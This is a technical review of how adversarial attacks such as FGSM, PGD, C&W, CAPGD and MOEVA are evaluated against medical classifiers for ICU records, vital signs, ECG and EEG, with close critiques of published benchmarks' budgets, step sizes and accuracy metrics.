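The attack's budget is d, a number of positions in a queue. Halving d from 8 to 4 reduced the successes on the first classifier from four in six to one in six. The attack has size zero in terms of ε, so even perfect robust accuracy at every voltage budget would not make the monitor safer against this attack. Vashagh and Vashagh suggest protecting the queue instead, by authenticating timestamps, rejecting stale feedback and limiting sudden changes in the threshold.

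## Tabular records and vital signs: keeping the attacked data valid

An attacked ECG may not resemble anything a heart would produce, but it is still a list of voltages that software can read. Attacked patient records can be more obviously invalid because their columns depend on each other. FGSM, PGD and C&W do not enforce these dependencies, so they can return a row that describes an impossible patient.

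Suppose a model predicts death in intensive care from min-max scaled columns, and an evaluator attacks one patient's row with FGSM at ε = 0.1. Each value in the row moves up or down by a tenth of its column's range in the dataset. That might be 20 beats a minute for heart rate, 20 mmHg for systolic blood pressure (the peak during each beat) and 12 mmHg for diastolic pressure (the low point between beats).

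| Column | Original | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest heart rate in 24 hours | 88 | 108 |
| Highest heart rate in 24 hours | 96 | 76 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 92 | 72 |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | 64 | 76 |
| Weight (kg) | 81 | 97 |
| Height (m) | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| Body mass index | 25 | 20 |
| Emergency admission | 1 | 0.9 |
| Planned admission | 0 | 0.1 |

The lowest heart rate is now above the highest, and the diastolic pressure is above the systolic. The body mass index no longer equals weight divided by height squared, which is 32 for the new values. The admission is coded as 0.9 emergency and 0.1 planned. Contradictions like these are likely because models often give closely related columns weights of opposite sign, and FGSM then pushes those columns in opposite directions.

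A database with basic checks would reject this row. If the model misclassifies it, the evaluator still doesn't know whether any valid row would have the same effect.

### Simple remedies

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts the rules for a table into four types: which columns the attacker cannot change, the minimum and maximum value in each column, the type of value (continuous, whole number or category), and the relationships between columns.

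Fixed columns need only a mask like the one for padded ECGs, with a 0 for every column the attacker cannot change. The set of fixed columns depends on the attacker. Someone who intercepts laboratory results can change a creatinine value but probably not the patient's age, which appears in many other records.

Per-feature budgets keep each change clinically small. They replace the single ε with a separate limit εᵢ for each column:

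x′ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

With limits of 5 mmHg and 5 beats a minute, the attacked blood pressure in the example is 87 over 69, which is possible, but the lowest heart rate becomes 93 and the highest 91, which is impossible. Tight limits make such contradictions rarer but don't prevent them.

Projection moves an invalid row to the nearest valid one. For a single column, it clips the value to the permitted range or rounds it to a whole number. If a row lists a day's minimum heart rate as 108 and its maximum as 76, projection sets both to the midpoint, 92. The new pair obeys the rule, but a heart rate that stays at exactly 92 all day is implausible.

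Categories need separate treatment. Rounding the admission columns to 0 or 1 restores the original value, emergency, and cancels the attack on them. Actually changing the category means switching one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.41. A budget of 0.1 rules this out, even though one wrong entry in a record is a small change in practice. An evaluator can instead limit how many categories may change and try the alternatives one by one.

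### Penalties and repair in CAPGD

Projection becomes difficult when many rules share columns, because fixing one relationship can break another. Constrained PGD (CPGD), a 2021 attack, puts the rules into the loss instead. It maximises

L(x′, y) − the sum of penalty(x′, rule) over all rules

Each penalty is zero when the row obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. A natural penalty for "lowest heart rate ≤ highest heart rate" is max(0, lowest − highest). For the attacked row, this penalty is 32 beats per minute, or 0.16 on the scaled data. Its gradient pushes the lowest value down and the highest value up until they meet, then becomes zero. For a formula such as body mass index, the penalty can be the absolute difference between the recorded and calculated values.

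A penalty makes violations less likely, but the attack will still break a rule if doing so raises the model's loss by more than the penalty. The evaluator must therefore check the finished row against every rule.

Simonetto and colleagues' own attack, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), keeps the penalties and changes the search in four ways:

1. It starts with a step of 2ε and halves the step at set checkpoints if progress has stalled, for example if the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint.
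2. It adds momentum, so each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.
3. After each step, it repairs every column that a formula defines. In the example, it would set the body mass index to 32.
4. It runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.

CAPGD is a much stronger attack than CPGD. Across four datasets and five networks, it found valid adversarial examples for 6,597 rows where CPGD and a third gradient attack, LowProFool, failed. It also succeeded on all 132 rows where CPGD succeeded.

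Much of this gap probably comes from CPGD's step sizes. CPGD ran for ten iterations in these tests, and its published schedule then gives steps of ε/10, ε/100, ε/1000 and so on. If the software scales each gradient to unit length, as ℓ2 versions of PGD normally do, these steps can move a row by at most about 11% of the budget ε in total.

Tests of CAPGD's separate components support the same conclusion. On intensive-care data, CAPGD reduced the robust accuracy of the TabTransformer network to 48.0%, but only to 64.9% without its adaptive steps. Removing the repair made almost no difference (48.2%), perhaps because most rules for that dataset are inequalities, which the repair does not handle. Removing it had a much larger effect on credit data with more complicated rules, where the robust accuracy of another network, TabNet, was 30.4% without the repair and 6.3% with it.

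### Searching without gradients

Some models have no useful gradient, and some rules leave a gradient attack unable to reach a valid row. MOEVA, which appeared in 2021 alongside CPGD, uses a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps a population of altered versions of one patient's row, combines and randomly changes them to make new ones, and retains the best. It scores each version by how low the model's probability for the correct class is, how far the row has moved from the original, and how badly it breaks the rules.

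MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on random forests and other models built from decision trees. However, it takes more computing time than CAPGD. With the settings of Simonetto and colleagues, MOEVA creates 100 new versions of each patient's record in each of 100 generations, or 10,000 in total, while CAPGD takes ten steps from each of two starting points.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then applies MOEVA only to the rows where CAPGD failed. An attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the altered row, the row obeys every rule, and the change is within the budget.

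### Results on intensive-care patients

WiDS, the only clinical dataset of the four, comes from a 2020 data-science competition. It has 91,713 intensive-care patients and 186 columns, with about 30 rules linking the columns. The task is to predict which patients will die, and 8.6% did. Simonetto and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and attacked only the records of patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted.

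The percentages below are shares of all patients who died. The last column gives the result of CAA on networks adversarially trained with PGD.

| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAA after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 65.1 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.6 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
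| STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 45.2 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 58.4 |

The five networks perform similarly without an attack but very differently under one. An evaluator who used only CPGD would have judged all five robust.

CAPGD did better than MOEVA on every network here, and took at most 5 seconds, compared with at least 48 for MOEVA. But on a botnet-detection dataset, CAPGD found no valid adversarial examples for any network, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's robust accuracy from 96.1% to zero. When run for 1,000 generations, MOEVA also reduced the robust accuracy of two other networks, RLN and VIME, to zero. So if a gradient attack fails on a table with many rules, that is weak evidence that the model is robust.

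If the columns run from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move one column by half its range, which for heart rate could be 100 beats a minute. If the attacker spreads it evenly over all 186 columns, each can move by less than 4% of its range. The budget rules out any change of category, because that has an ℓ2 norm of 1.41. Per-feature budgets would fit clinical data better.

Robust accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, except that CAA left TabNet at 1.9% with a budget of 1 and at 5.2% with a budget of 5. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so at the larger budget the search must have missed valid changes that would have fooled the model.

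### Invalid rows and collapsed models

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended these tests to more than 200 models and a fifth dataset. It combined adversarial training with six ways of generating extra training rows, and none was consistently best. It also included attacks that ignored the relationships between columns, and these results show how invalid rows can distort an evaluation.

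The unconstrained attack often appeared to do no damage, although it should do more than the constrained attack because it allows more changes. On the credit data, RLN's accuracy was 68.3% both without an attack and under the unconstrained attack, while the constrained attack reduced it to zero. The adversarially trained STG network on WiDS stayed at 62.6% under the unconstrained attack and fell to 45.2% under the constrained one.

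This happens because the benchmark replaces any invalid row an attack returns with the original row and credits the model with a correct answer. The unconstrained attack may have caused many misclassifications, but only on records that no real patient could have. An evaluator who runs ordinary PGD and then discards the invalid results will overestimate robustness in the same way, so the attack has to apply the validity rules from the start of its search.

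Measuring robust accuracy only on patients who died can also mislead, because a model that predicted death for every patient would score 100% and have no clinical value. After adversarial training, TabNet appears to detect 98.4% of deaths on WiDS without an attack and 58.4% under CAA. But the benchmark's detailed results show that its accuracy over all patients was only 10.4%, because it predicted death for nearly everyone. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 means no better than chance, was 0.003.

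Of the other four networks, TabTransformer gained most from adversarial training and VIME gained almost nothing. STG got worse on this measure, partly because it predicted death less often afterwards. The benchmark lists STG's robust accuracy before adversarial training as 50.3%, but the earlier paper lists it as 63.8%. The lower figure matches VIME's in the neighbouring column, so it may be a copying error.

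### Tabular foundation models

The five networks above date from 2018 to 2021. Since then, researchers have developed foundation models for tables, which are large networks pretrained on artificial datasets. A hospital could use such a model without training it, by supplying a set of past patients with known outcomes, called the context. The model would predict a new patient's outcome by comparing that patient with those in the context.

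Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They gave each model up to 10,000 rows of context. On WiDS, the models still predicted the following shares of deaths:

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |
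| XGBoost (decision trees) | 80.4 | not applicable | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 49.3 | not applicable | 11.0 |
| STG | 77.6 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

Both foundation models made better predictions overall, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, but were less robust to attack than four of the five older networks.

The difference between CAPGD and CAA also matters more for foundation models. Adding MOEVA lowered TabPFNv2's robust accuracy by 18 percentage points, but STG's by less than one. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, TabICL's robust accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD and only 20.2% under CAA. Testing a foundation model with a gradient attack alone can therefore miss most of its weakness. Even the CAA figures are probably too high, because robust accuracy on WiDS was still falling when Djilani and colleagues doubled the number of search generations to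 200.

They simplified both models by running one internal copy instead of averaging the predictions of the usual four. This did not significantly change accuracy on clean data, but it could affect robustness more.

An attacker may not need access to the target model. Adversarial rows computed on TabTransformer reduced TabPFNv2 to 54.7% and TabICL to 56.4% on WiDS. Rows computed on TabNet reduced the random forest to 11.9%, almost as low as a direct attack did. A foundation model is also a convenient substitute for the target in a transfer attack, because it needs little data. On WiDS, an attacker with a tenth of the target's context did nearly as well as one with all of it.

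Djilani and colleagues tested a new defence that changes a foundation model's context instead of its weights. They replaced the rows in the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. On the credit data, this raised the model's robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%, compared with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG network.

### TabAttackBench

He and colleagues' benchmark applies attacks designed for images to tabular data without enforcing relationships between columns. It runs FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool against logistic regression, a simple neural network and two transformers, TabTransformer and FTTransformer. Its only medical dataset, BreastCancer, has 569 rows, 114 of them for testing, so one test row changes a result by almost one percentage point.

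Each BreastCancer row describes cell nuclei in a tissue sample. Ten properties, including radius, perimeter and area, each have a mean, a standard error and a "worst" value. A valid attack would have to keep these consistent, since a larger radius normally means a larger perimeter. He et al. measured how unusual each change was, given the correlations between columns. Even C&W and DeepFool, which make small changes, produced outliers in 67% to 93% of cases. He et al. suggest this is because the data form a compact cluster. The strong correlations explain it more specifically, since raising the radius slightly while lowering the perimeter is a small change in ℓ2 but a very unusual one.

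FGSM, BIM and PGD had nearly identical success rates on several of the larger datasets, as expected if the models are close to linear within the perturbation budget. On BreastCancer, PGD was clearly better than the others against the two transformers, so an evaluator can't assume that FGSM is enough.

With its very short search, C&W sometimes did barely better than random noise. For logistic regression on two datasets, it changed no columns. An attack that fails and returns the original row gets a perfect score for being hard to notice, so C&W's small average changes partly reflect its failures.

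A related problem affects the benchmark's combined score for how noticeable an attack is. The score is a harmonic mean of four measures, which He and colleagues chose because it is sensitive to low values, but low values here mean that the attack is less noticeable. An attack that does very well on one measure can therefore get a good overall score despite doing badly on the other three.

#### Larger budgets, fewer successes

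As the perturbation budget grew, BIM's success rate against FTTransformer fell from about 35% to almost zero at the largest budget on BreastCancer, and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE, a physics dataset. A larger budget cannot make a model safer, so the attack must have failed to find changes that it had found at smaller budgets.

He and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop: the steps were too large, and the attack may cross the decision boundary more than once. Repeated crossings can contribute only because BIM returns its last point, even if an earlier one fooled the model. When they reduced the step setting from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the drop disappeared. This supports the first explanation, but because they changed both settings at once, it is unclear which mattered more.

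The original setting of 0.2 also conflicts with the paper's description of its method, which gives ten steps of ε/10. Steps that small should have made PGD look weaker than FGSM on logistic regression, but the curves are nearly identical, which suggests that the experiments used larger steps than described.

#### A distance that the stated budget forbids

He et al. say they compared the size of the changes made by FGSM, BIM and PGD at a standard ε of 0.3. BreastCancer has 30 columns, so the largest possible ℓ2 change at that ε is 0.3 × √30 = 1.64. However, they report an average of 2.11 for PGD against FTTransformer. They attribute this to PGD's way of optimising, which they say can make the ℓ2 distance "explode", but no way of optimising can exceed the limit.

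The paper's appendix suggests a simpler explanation. It lists a separate budget for each combination of attack, model and dataset, and the distances were probably measured at those budgets. The budget for this combination is 1, which allows an ℓ2 change of up to 5.48. Results on two other datasets fit this explanation. On phoneme, which has five columns, PGD's reported change of 1.27 against logistic regression exceeds the limit of 0.67 at ε = 0.3 but is possible at the listed budget of 1. On white wine quality, which has 11 columns, a change of 1.33 exceeds the limit of 0.99 at ε = 0.3 but is possible at the listed budget of 0.5.

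The paper reports that PGD changed the BreastCancer rows six times as much as BIM did, but the appendix lists a budget for PGD ten times as large as BIM's. If the appendix is right, the comparison between the attacks is unfair.

#### Why PGD changes categories

On the three datasets with categorical columns, FGSM and BIM left nearly all of the yes/no columns unchanged when attacking the neural networks, while PGD changed about half. The paper attributes this to PGD's projection, which it says helps the attack move between categories. But under an ℓ∞ budget, BIM's clipping has the same effect as PGD's projection, so the projection can't explain why the two attacks differ.

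PGD's random start adds a random number to each column, and the software then clips the data to the range from 0 to 1. A yes/no column at 0 returns to 0 if the number is negative, and a column at 1 returns to 1 if the number is positive. On average, half of the yes/no columns stay changed.

The sizes of the changes support this. For n yes/no columns, the random start alone should produce an ℓ2 change of about ε√(n/6).

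| Dataset and model | Yes/no columns | Listed ε for PGD | Expected from the random start | Reported for all columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, simple neural network | 99 | 1 | 4.06 | 4.42 |
| Adult, FTTransformer | 99 | 0.5 | 2.03 | 2.25 |
| COMPAS, FTTransformer | 50 | 1 | 2.89 | 3.14 |

The numerical columns can account for the small remainder in each row. This is an inference from the published numbers, which agree closely with it.

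It also changes the meaning of the result for FGSM and BIM. He and colleagues conclude that these attacks mainly target numerical columns. But FGSM changes every column whose gradient is not exactly zero, however small. If it leaves almost all the yes/no columns unchanged, their gradients are probably zero, perhaps because the software converts each group of them back into a category number before passing it to the network. In that case, none of the three attacks searched the categories. PGD only added noise to them, and the networks' robustness to a wrong diagnosis code or admission type remains untested.

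### Vital signs over time

A stream of vital signs needs all four types of rule and some additional ones for time. Glucose, for example, cannot jump arbitrarily between readings. If r is the largest plausible change from one reading to the next, the penalty for a whole stream is the sum of

max(0, |xₜ − xₜ₋₁| − r)

over all readings. Suppose r is 15 mg/dL, the patient's true glucose is steady at 110, and the attacker wants the monitor to show 150. A single false reading would break the rule. The attacker has to spread the rise over at least three readings, such as 125, 140 and 150, and so has to begin ten minutes earlier if readings arrive every five minutes.

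Checks that compare instruments can limit an attacker further. Suppose a monitor raises a warning when the heart rate from the ECG and the pulse rate from the optical sensor differ by more than 5 beats a minute. An attacker who controls only the ECG can then shift the heart rate by only about 5 beats a minute without triggering the warning. An attacker who controls both streams can avoid it by changing them together.

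Such plausibility filters are sensible protection, but they can mislead evaluators in the same way as invalid rows in a table. If an evaluator runs PGD without the filter and then counts every rejected stream as a success for the model, the result may be poor evidence of how the model handles attacks that stay within the filter's limits. An attacker has good reason to keep the readings believable if they must pass such a filter or convince a patient who approves each insulin dose.

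In hourly intensive-care data, software often fills in a missing measurement with the last known value. If a creatinine result from 6:00 fills the next 11 hours, the model receives 12 equal numbers from one blood test. An attacker can change the test result but not the 12 cells separately, so the evaluator should add up the gradients of all 12 cells and apply the same change to each.

Summary columns are harder to attack in one direction than in the other. An attacker can lower a patient's minimum heart rate for the day with one false low reading, but raising it from 88 to 93 requires altering every reading below 93. If the attack changes the summary row directly, both changes are equally easy. Attacking the original readings and recalculating the summaries preserves the difference in difficulty and also keeps the minimum from exceeding the maximum.

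### Health records and network traffic

A multi-year health record is a sequence of visits, each with its own diagnosis, procedure and drug codes. An attacker can add, remove or replace a code but cannot change it by a fraction, so the natural budget is the number of edits. Gradients can suggest which codes matter most, but the evaluator has to make each edit in full and rerun the model, because the actual effect may differ from the gradient's prediction. Some edits also require others. A record that loses its diabetes diagnosis but keeps years of insulin prescriptions would look wrong to a clinician, even if every code is valid.

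Some datasets for detecting intrusions into networks of medical devices put traffic statistics and patient readings in the same row, and the two need different rules. The botnet data in the tests of Simonetto and colleagues provide examples for traffic, where a packet on certain ports can't exceed 1,500 bytes and an attacker can't reduce the number of connections. Heart rates and blood pressures need physiological limits instead, and an intruder who only sends traffic may have no control over them.

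An attack can also change which label is correct. If a row counts as an intrusion because of its network traffic, changing the recorded heart rate does not change the label. But if the intrusion is a falsified heart rate, an attack that restores the true reading removes the intrusion. The detector is then right to classify the row as normal, and the evaluator should not count this as an error.

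## How results compare across the three attacks

When FGSM and PGD attack the same model with the same norm and perturbation budget, PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM does. PGD searches a region that includes the altered input FGSM produces, so a perfect search would find an input at least as damaging. PGD's search is imperfect, so on a few inputs it may miss a change that FGSM finds. But if PGD does clearly less damage than FGSM, either PGD ran for too few steps or the two attacks were not run on the same model.

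Two more checks follow from the same reasoning. A larger perturbation budget cannot make a model more accurate under the best possible attack. An attack that uses only the model's predicted class should not reduce accuracy much more than a converged white-box attack with the same budget.

C&W does not fit into this ordering because its usual ℓ2 version has no perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it generally more powerful than FGSM. A higher success rate supports that claim only if the study also reports the size of C&W's perturbations or counts only successes within a stated ℓ2 limit.

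### Accuracy against budget

A curve of accuracy against budget lets a reader compare attacks at every budget, not just one. An evaluator can draw it as follows:

1. Fix the norm, the data scale and the test inputs, and run FGSM and PGD at several budgets.
2. For each input, record the smallest budget at which the attack caused an error. Record zero if the model was wrong before the attack.
3. For C&W, record the length of the shortest successful change, measured in the same norm.
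4. For each budget on the horizontal axis, plot the share of inputs whose recorded value is larger.

Each curve starts at the clean accuracy and never rises as the perturbation grows. A combined curve, which uses the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each input, is the best available estimate of robust accuracy.

The bedside alarm example illustrates how to read the curves. Suppose again that 100 deteriorating patients have alarm logits spread evenly between 0 and 1.04. The table gives the percentage of alarms that still sound.

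| Budget | FGSM or PGD, ℓ∞ | C&W changes measured in ℓ∞ | C&W changes measured in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75 | 80 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 61 | 73 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 41 | 59 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 22 | 45 |

The two ℓ∞ columns can be compared with each other. C&W looks weaker in them because it minimised the ℓ2 norm, but each of its successes is an adversarial example within the ℓ∞ budget. The last column belongs on a separate chart because it uses a different norm.

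Testing at a single budget can also give the wrong impression of which model is more robust. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise from EEG which movement a person was imagining. They trained one version of EEGNet, a small convolutional network, on PGD examples with ε = 0.01 and another with ε = 0.05, measured in standard deviations of the signal.

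| PGD budget in the test | Trained at 0.01 | Trained at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 67.5% |
| 0.01 | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 0.03 | 51.3% | 59.3% |
| 0.05 | 36.7% | 53.2% |

The curves cross at a budget of about 0.014. The first network would look better in a study that tested only at 0.01, but worse by more than 16 percentage points in one that tested only at 0.05.

Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, recommend such curves for EEG seizure detectors because a single setting can understate or overstate the risk. However, their PGD settings would distort the curve. The attack takes ten steps of 0.01, so from a clean start it can move an input by at most 0.1, while the budgets run from 0.01 to 1. Its results at 0.5, 0.8 and 1 should therefore be the same as at 0.1, and PGD could look weaker than FGSM at the larger budgets only because of its step settings.

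A seizure alarm also needs separate curves for missed seizures and false alarms. When Mohammadi and Zarei increased the random noise added to the recordings from weak to strong, the share of seizures their detector found fell from 57% to 36%, but false alarms also fell, from 16.7 to 1.5 a day. A plot of false alarms alone would therefore make the noise look beneficial. Their attacks can push the detector towards "seizure" or away from it, so an evaluator can draw both curves.

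### Studies with several attacks on one task

Çelik and Güllü (2025), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on ECG Classification in Federated Learning via Adversarial Training*, ran FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W on the MIT-BIH ECG dataset. In federated learning, hospitals or devices, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data and send only the weights to a server, which averages them. Çelik and Güllü divided the training heartbeats among ten simulated clients, five of which trained in each of ten rounds. In the defended version, each client added a PGD-attacked copy of every heartbeat to its training batches.

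Each input was a 180-sample heartbeat scaled from 0 to 1. FGSM, BIM and PGD had a perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, and BIM and PGD had enough steps to cross the whole permitted range. C&W ran for 50 steps with c = 1, κ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.01.

*ECG-ATK-GAN* (Hossain et al., 2021) covers more attacks but is harder to interpret. Its model is a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator of artificial ECGs against a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator also classifies the heartbeat and detects whether the signal has been attacked. Hossain et al. compared the model with earlier classifiers by Shaker et al., Kachuee et al. and Acharya et al. They tested with FGSM, BIM, PGD, an ℓ∞ version of C&W, and two attacks that use only the predicted class, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump.

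The accuracies that Hossain and colleagues report match the average of four yes/no accuracies, one for each class, rather than the share of heartbeats classified correctly. They report 77.2% for Acharya's network under FGSM, but it recognised only 53.3% of normal beats, which make up 91% of the test set, and about 66% of each other type, or 54.4% of all beats. In the four-class average, each misclassified beat counts as an error for its true class and its predicted class, but as a correct answer for the other two. Each error therefore lowers the average by only half as much as it lowers the share of beats classified correctly. This explanation fits all 28 accuracies in the MIT-BIH comparison to within half a percentage point.

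In the next table, the accuracies for Hossain and colleagues are therefore recalculated from their class counts and the share of each class recognised. The EEGNet rows give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. All values are percentages.

| Study and model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çelik and Güllü, ordinary | 98.4 | 73.9 | 35.1 | 7.5 | 0.031; C&W unlimited |
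| Çelik and Güllü, trained on PGD | 97.6 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 46.7 | 0.031; C&W unlimited |
| Hossain and colleagues, ECG-ATK-GAN | 97.8 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 0.01; C&W 0.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, Shaker's network | 97.1 | 84.6 | 92.6 | 90.5 | 0.01; C&W 0.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, Kachuee's network | 96.2 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 83.6 | 0.01; C&W 0.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, Acharya's network | 92.5 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 62.3 | 0.01; C&W 0.1 |
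| Chen and colleagues, EEGNet, ordinary | 60.8 | 8.9 | 7.7 | not run | 0.03 standard deviations |
| Chen and colleagues, EEGNet, aligned and trained on PGD | 70.7 | 58.8 | 58.8 | not run | 0.03 standard deviations |
| Chowdhury and Hossain, EEG images | 88.2 | 73.0 | not reported | not run | not stated |

The studies from before 2025 tested small networks that are now old. Of the newer studies, only the one by Çelik and Güllü reports results for all three attacks. None of the studies in the table uses optical pulse signals (PPG).

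### When PGD and FGSM agree

Çelik and Güllü's results follow the predicted order, as do those of Chen and colleagues, apart from tiny differences. The gap between attacks varies widely. On the ordinary ECG network, PGD left accuracy 39 percentage points lower than FGSM did. BIM's result was within a quarter of a point of PGD's, as expected, since the two attacks differ mainly in their starting point.

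In tests of EEG networks on data from nine people imagining four movements, the PGD and FGSM results never differed by more than 1.3 points. The budgets were large enough to matter, since the ordinary EEGNet fell from 60.8% to about 1% under PGD at ε = 0.05. The loss of these networks must therefore be nearly linear over that distance, so one step works almost as well as 20. He et al. also found little difference between the two attacks on several tabular datasets.

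After adversarial training, the gap on ECGs shrank to 0.6 points. On EEGs, accuracy was sometimes slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM, by at most 0.14 points in the four-movement tests. The test set has 2,592 recordings and each experiment ran three times, so 0.14 points is about 11 decisions out of 7,776. An imperfect search easily explains reversals of this size.

Chen and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a fixed combination of two PGD variants, a minimum-norm attack and a gradient-free random search. In the four-movement tests, it lowered accuracy by at most about 0.6 points more than PGD, which is good evidence that their PGD attack had converged.

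Before training, they used Euclidean alignment, which rescales and mixes the EEG channels so that recordings from different sessions have similar statistics. With alignment, the ordinary EEGNet's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03 rose from 7.7% to 34.7% on the four-movement data but fell from 4.7% to 0.6% on a six-movement dataset. PGD changes the data after alignment, so the same ε allows different voltage changes with and without alignment. This change of units may account for part of either difference in accuracy.

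Testing with FGSM alone can greatly overstate robustness when the loss is far from linear. *Lightweight MobileNetV1+GRU for ECG Biometric Authentication* (2025) calls its models, which identify people by their heartbeats, highly robust on three of four datasets based on white-box FGSM attacks. Çelik and Güllü's ordinary network was 73.9% accurate under FGSM but 35.1% accurate under PGD at the same perturbation budget. The authentication models could show a similar drop under PGD.

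### C&W without distances

Çelik and Güllü's adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 94.8% under PGD but only 46.7% under C&W. They do not report how far each attack moved the inputs, so the result does not show that C&W was better at finding adversarial examples.

The settings allowed C&W much larger changes than PGD. A PGD change that moves all 180 samples by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 0.42. C&W with c = 1 minimises the squared length of the change plus the lead of the correct logit. If that lead is 9 at the start, the sum also starts at 9, and any successful change shorter than 3 lowers it. C&W could therefore produce changes up to about seven times as long as PGD's maximum. Whether it did depends on the network's logits and on how far the attack can move in 50 steps.

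The fixed c also makes it harder to compare stages of training. Both networks had their highest accuracy under C&W after the first training round and did worse later. Training usually increases the lead of the correct logit, which allows C&W to make larger perturbations. Some of the decline may therefore reflect these larger perturbations rather than a weaker network.

Çelik and Güllü have published their code, so an evaluator could check this directly by saving every C&W perturbation and counting only those that move no sample by more than 8/255. The resulting accuracy would be comparable with the PGD result, but it would probably still overestimate robustness because C&W minimises a different norm. Running PGD with an ℓ2 budget would give a better comparison.

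### Why the order reverses in ECG-ATK-GAN

Hossain and colleagues' results contradict the predictions in several places. Shaker's network correctly classified 84.6% of heartbeats under FGSM and 92.6% under PGD, with the same budget of 0.01. On the other three models, C&W lowered accuracy less than PGD did, despite having ten times the budget. HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted class, reduced ECG-ATK-GAN's accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 96.5% under PGD.

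Near-linearity cannot explain the result on Shaker's network, because it would make FGSM and PGD equally effective. Too few PGD steps could explain it, but the step counts are missing. More likely, the attacks were not made against the network being tested. Hossain and colleagues write that their attacks target their own discriminator, and they describe creating the attacked heartbeats before the final training. If they reused those heartbeats to test the other classifiers, those tests used transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues found that FGSM can beat an iterative attack in that setting on image networks.

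The weak C&W results fit this explanation too. A minimum-norm attack with κ = 0 stops just past the decision boundary of the network it attacks, even when the larger budget would let it go further. Another network, or the same one after more training, will often have its boundary in a slightly different place and still classify the heartbeat correctly.

The columns may not refer to the same trained network. Hossain and colleagues say they trained all the models on "their respective attacked and non-attacked training samples", which suggests a separate version for each attack. On PTB, a dataset of normal and heart attack ECGs, Acharya's network had an accuracy of 79.8% without an attack and 84.1% under both FGSM and PGD. A working white-box attack on one fixed network would be unlikely to raise its accuracy, but separate training would explain the rise.

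Unequal budgets most likely explain the HopSkipJump results. The paper gives no budget for this attack and attributes the poor results to overly noisy signals with no clear pattern. The Boundary Attack also did more damage to ECG-ATK-GAN than PGD did, at a stated ε of 0.01. The Boundary Attack starts from a large change and gradually reduces it, so its ε may be a step setting rather than a limit on the final change.

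### How a rare heartbeat disappears from the average

Hossain and colleagues' test set has 19,327 heartbeats, of which 17,571 are normal and 157 are fusion beats, in which a normal and a ventricular beat merge. A classifier that labelled every beat normal would be 90.9% accurate, but it would score 95.5% on the measure the paper reports as accuracy.

Under BIM, the reported accuracy of Shaker's network fell from 98.6% without an attack to 96.2%. Its sensitivity to fusion beats, the share it recognised, fell from 87.2% to 55.4%, so it missed about 70 of the 157 instead of 20. Those 50 extra errors lower overall accuracy by only 0.26 percentage points, and missing all 157 would lower it by 0.8 points.

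The choice of average can also change which attack looks stronger. The next table compares overall accuracy with balanced accuracy, both calculated from Hossain and colleagues' results.

| Model | Overall, FGSM | Overall, PGD | Balanced, FGSM | Balanced, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-ATK-GAN | 96.8 | 96.5 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| Shaker's network | 84.6 | 92.6 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Kachuee's network | 72.9 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
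| Acharya's network | 54.4 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 58.0 |

On Kachuee's network, FGSM lowers overall accuracy slightly more than PGD does, but this advantage disappears in balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally. On ECG-ATK-GAN, PGD looks slightly stronger by overall accuracy but is clearly weaker by balanced accuracy, mainly because FGSM made the model misclassify many more fusion beats. On Shaker's network, FGSM is much stronger than PGD by both measures, so class imbalance cannot explain the difference.

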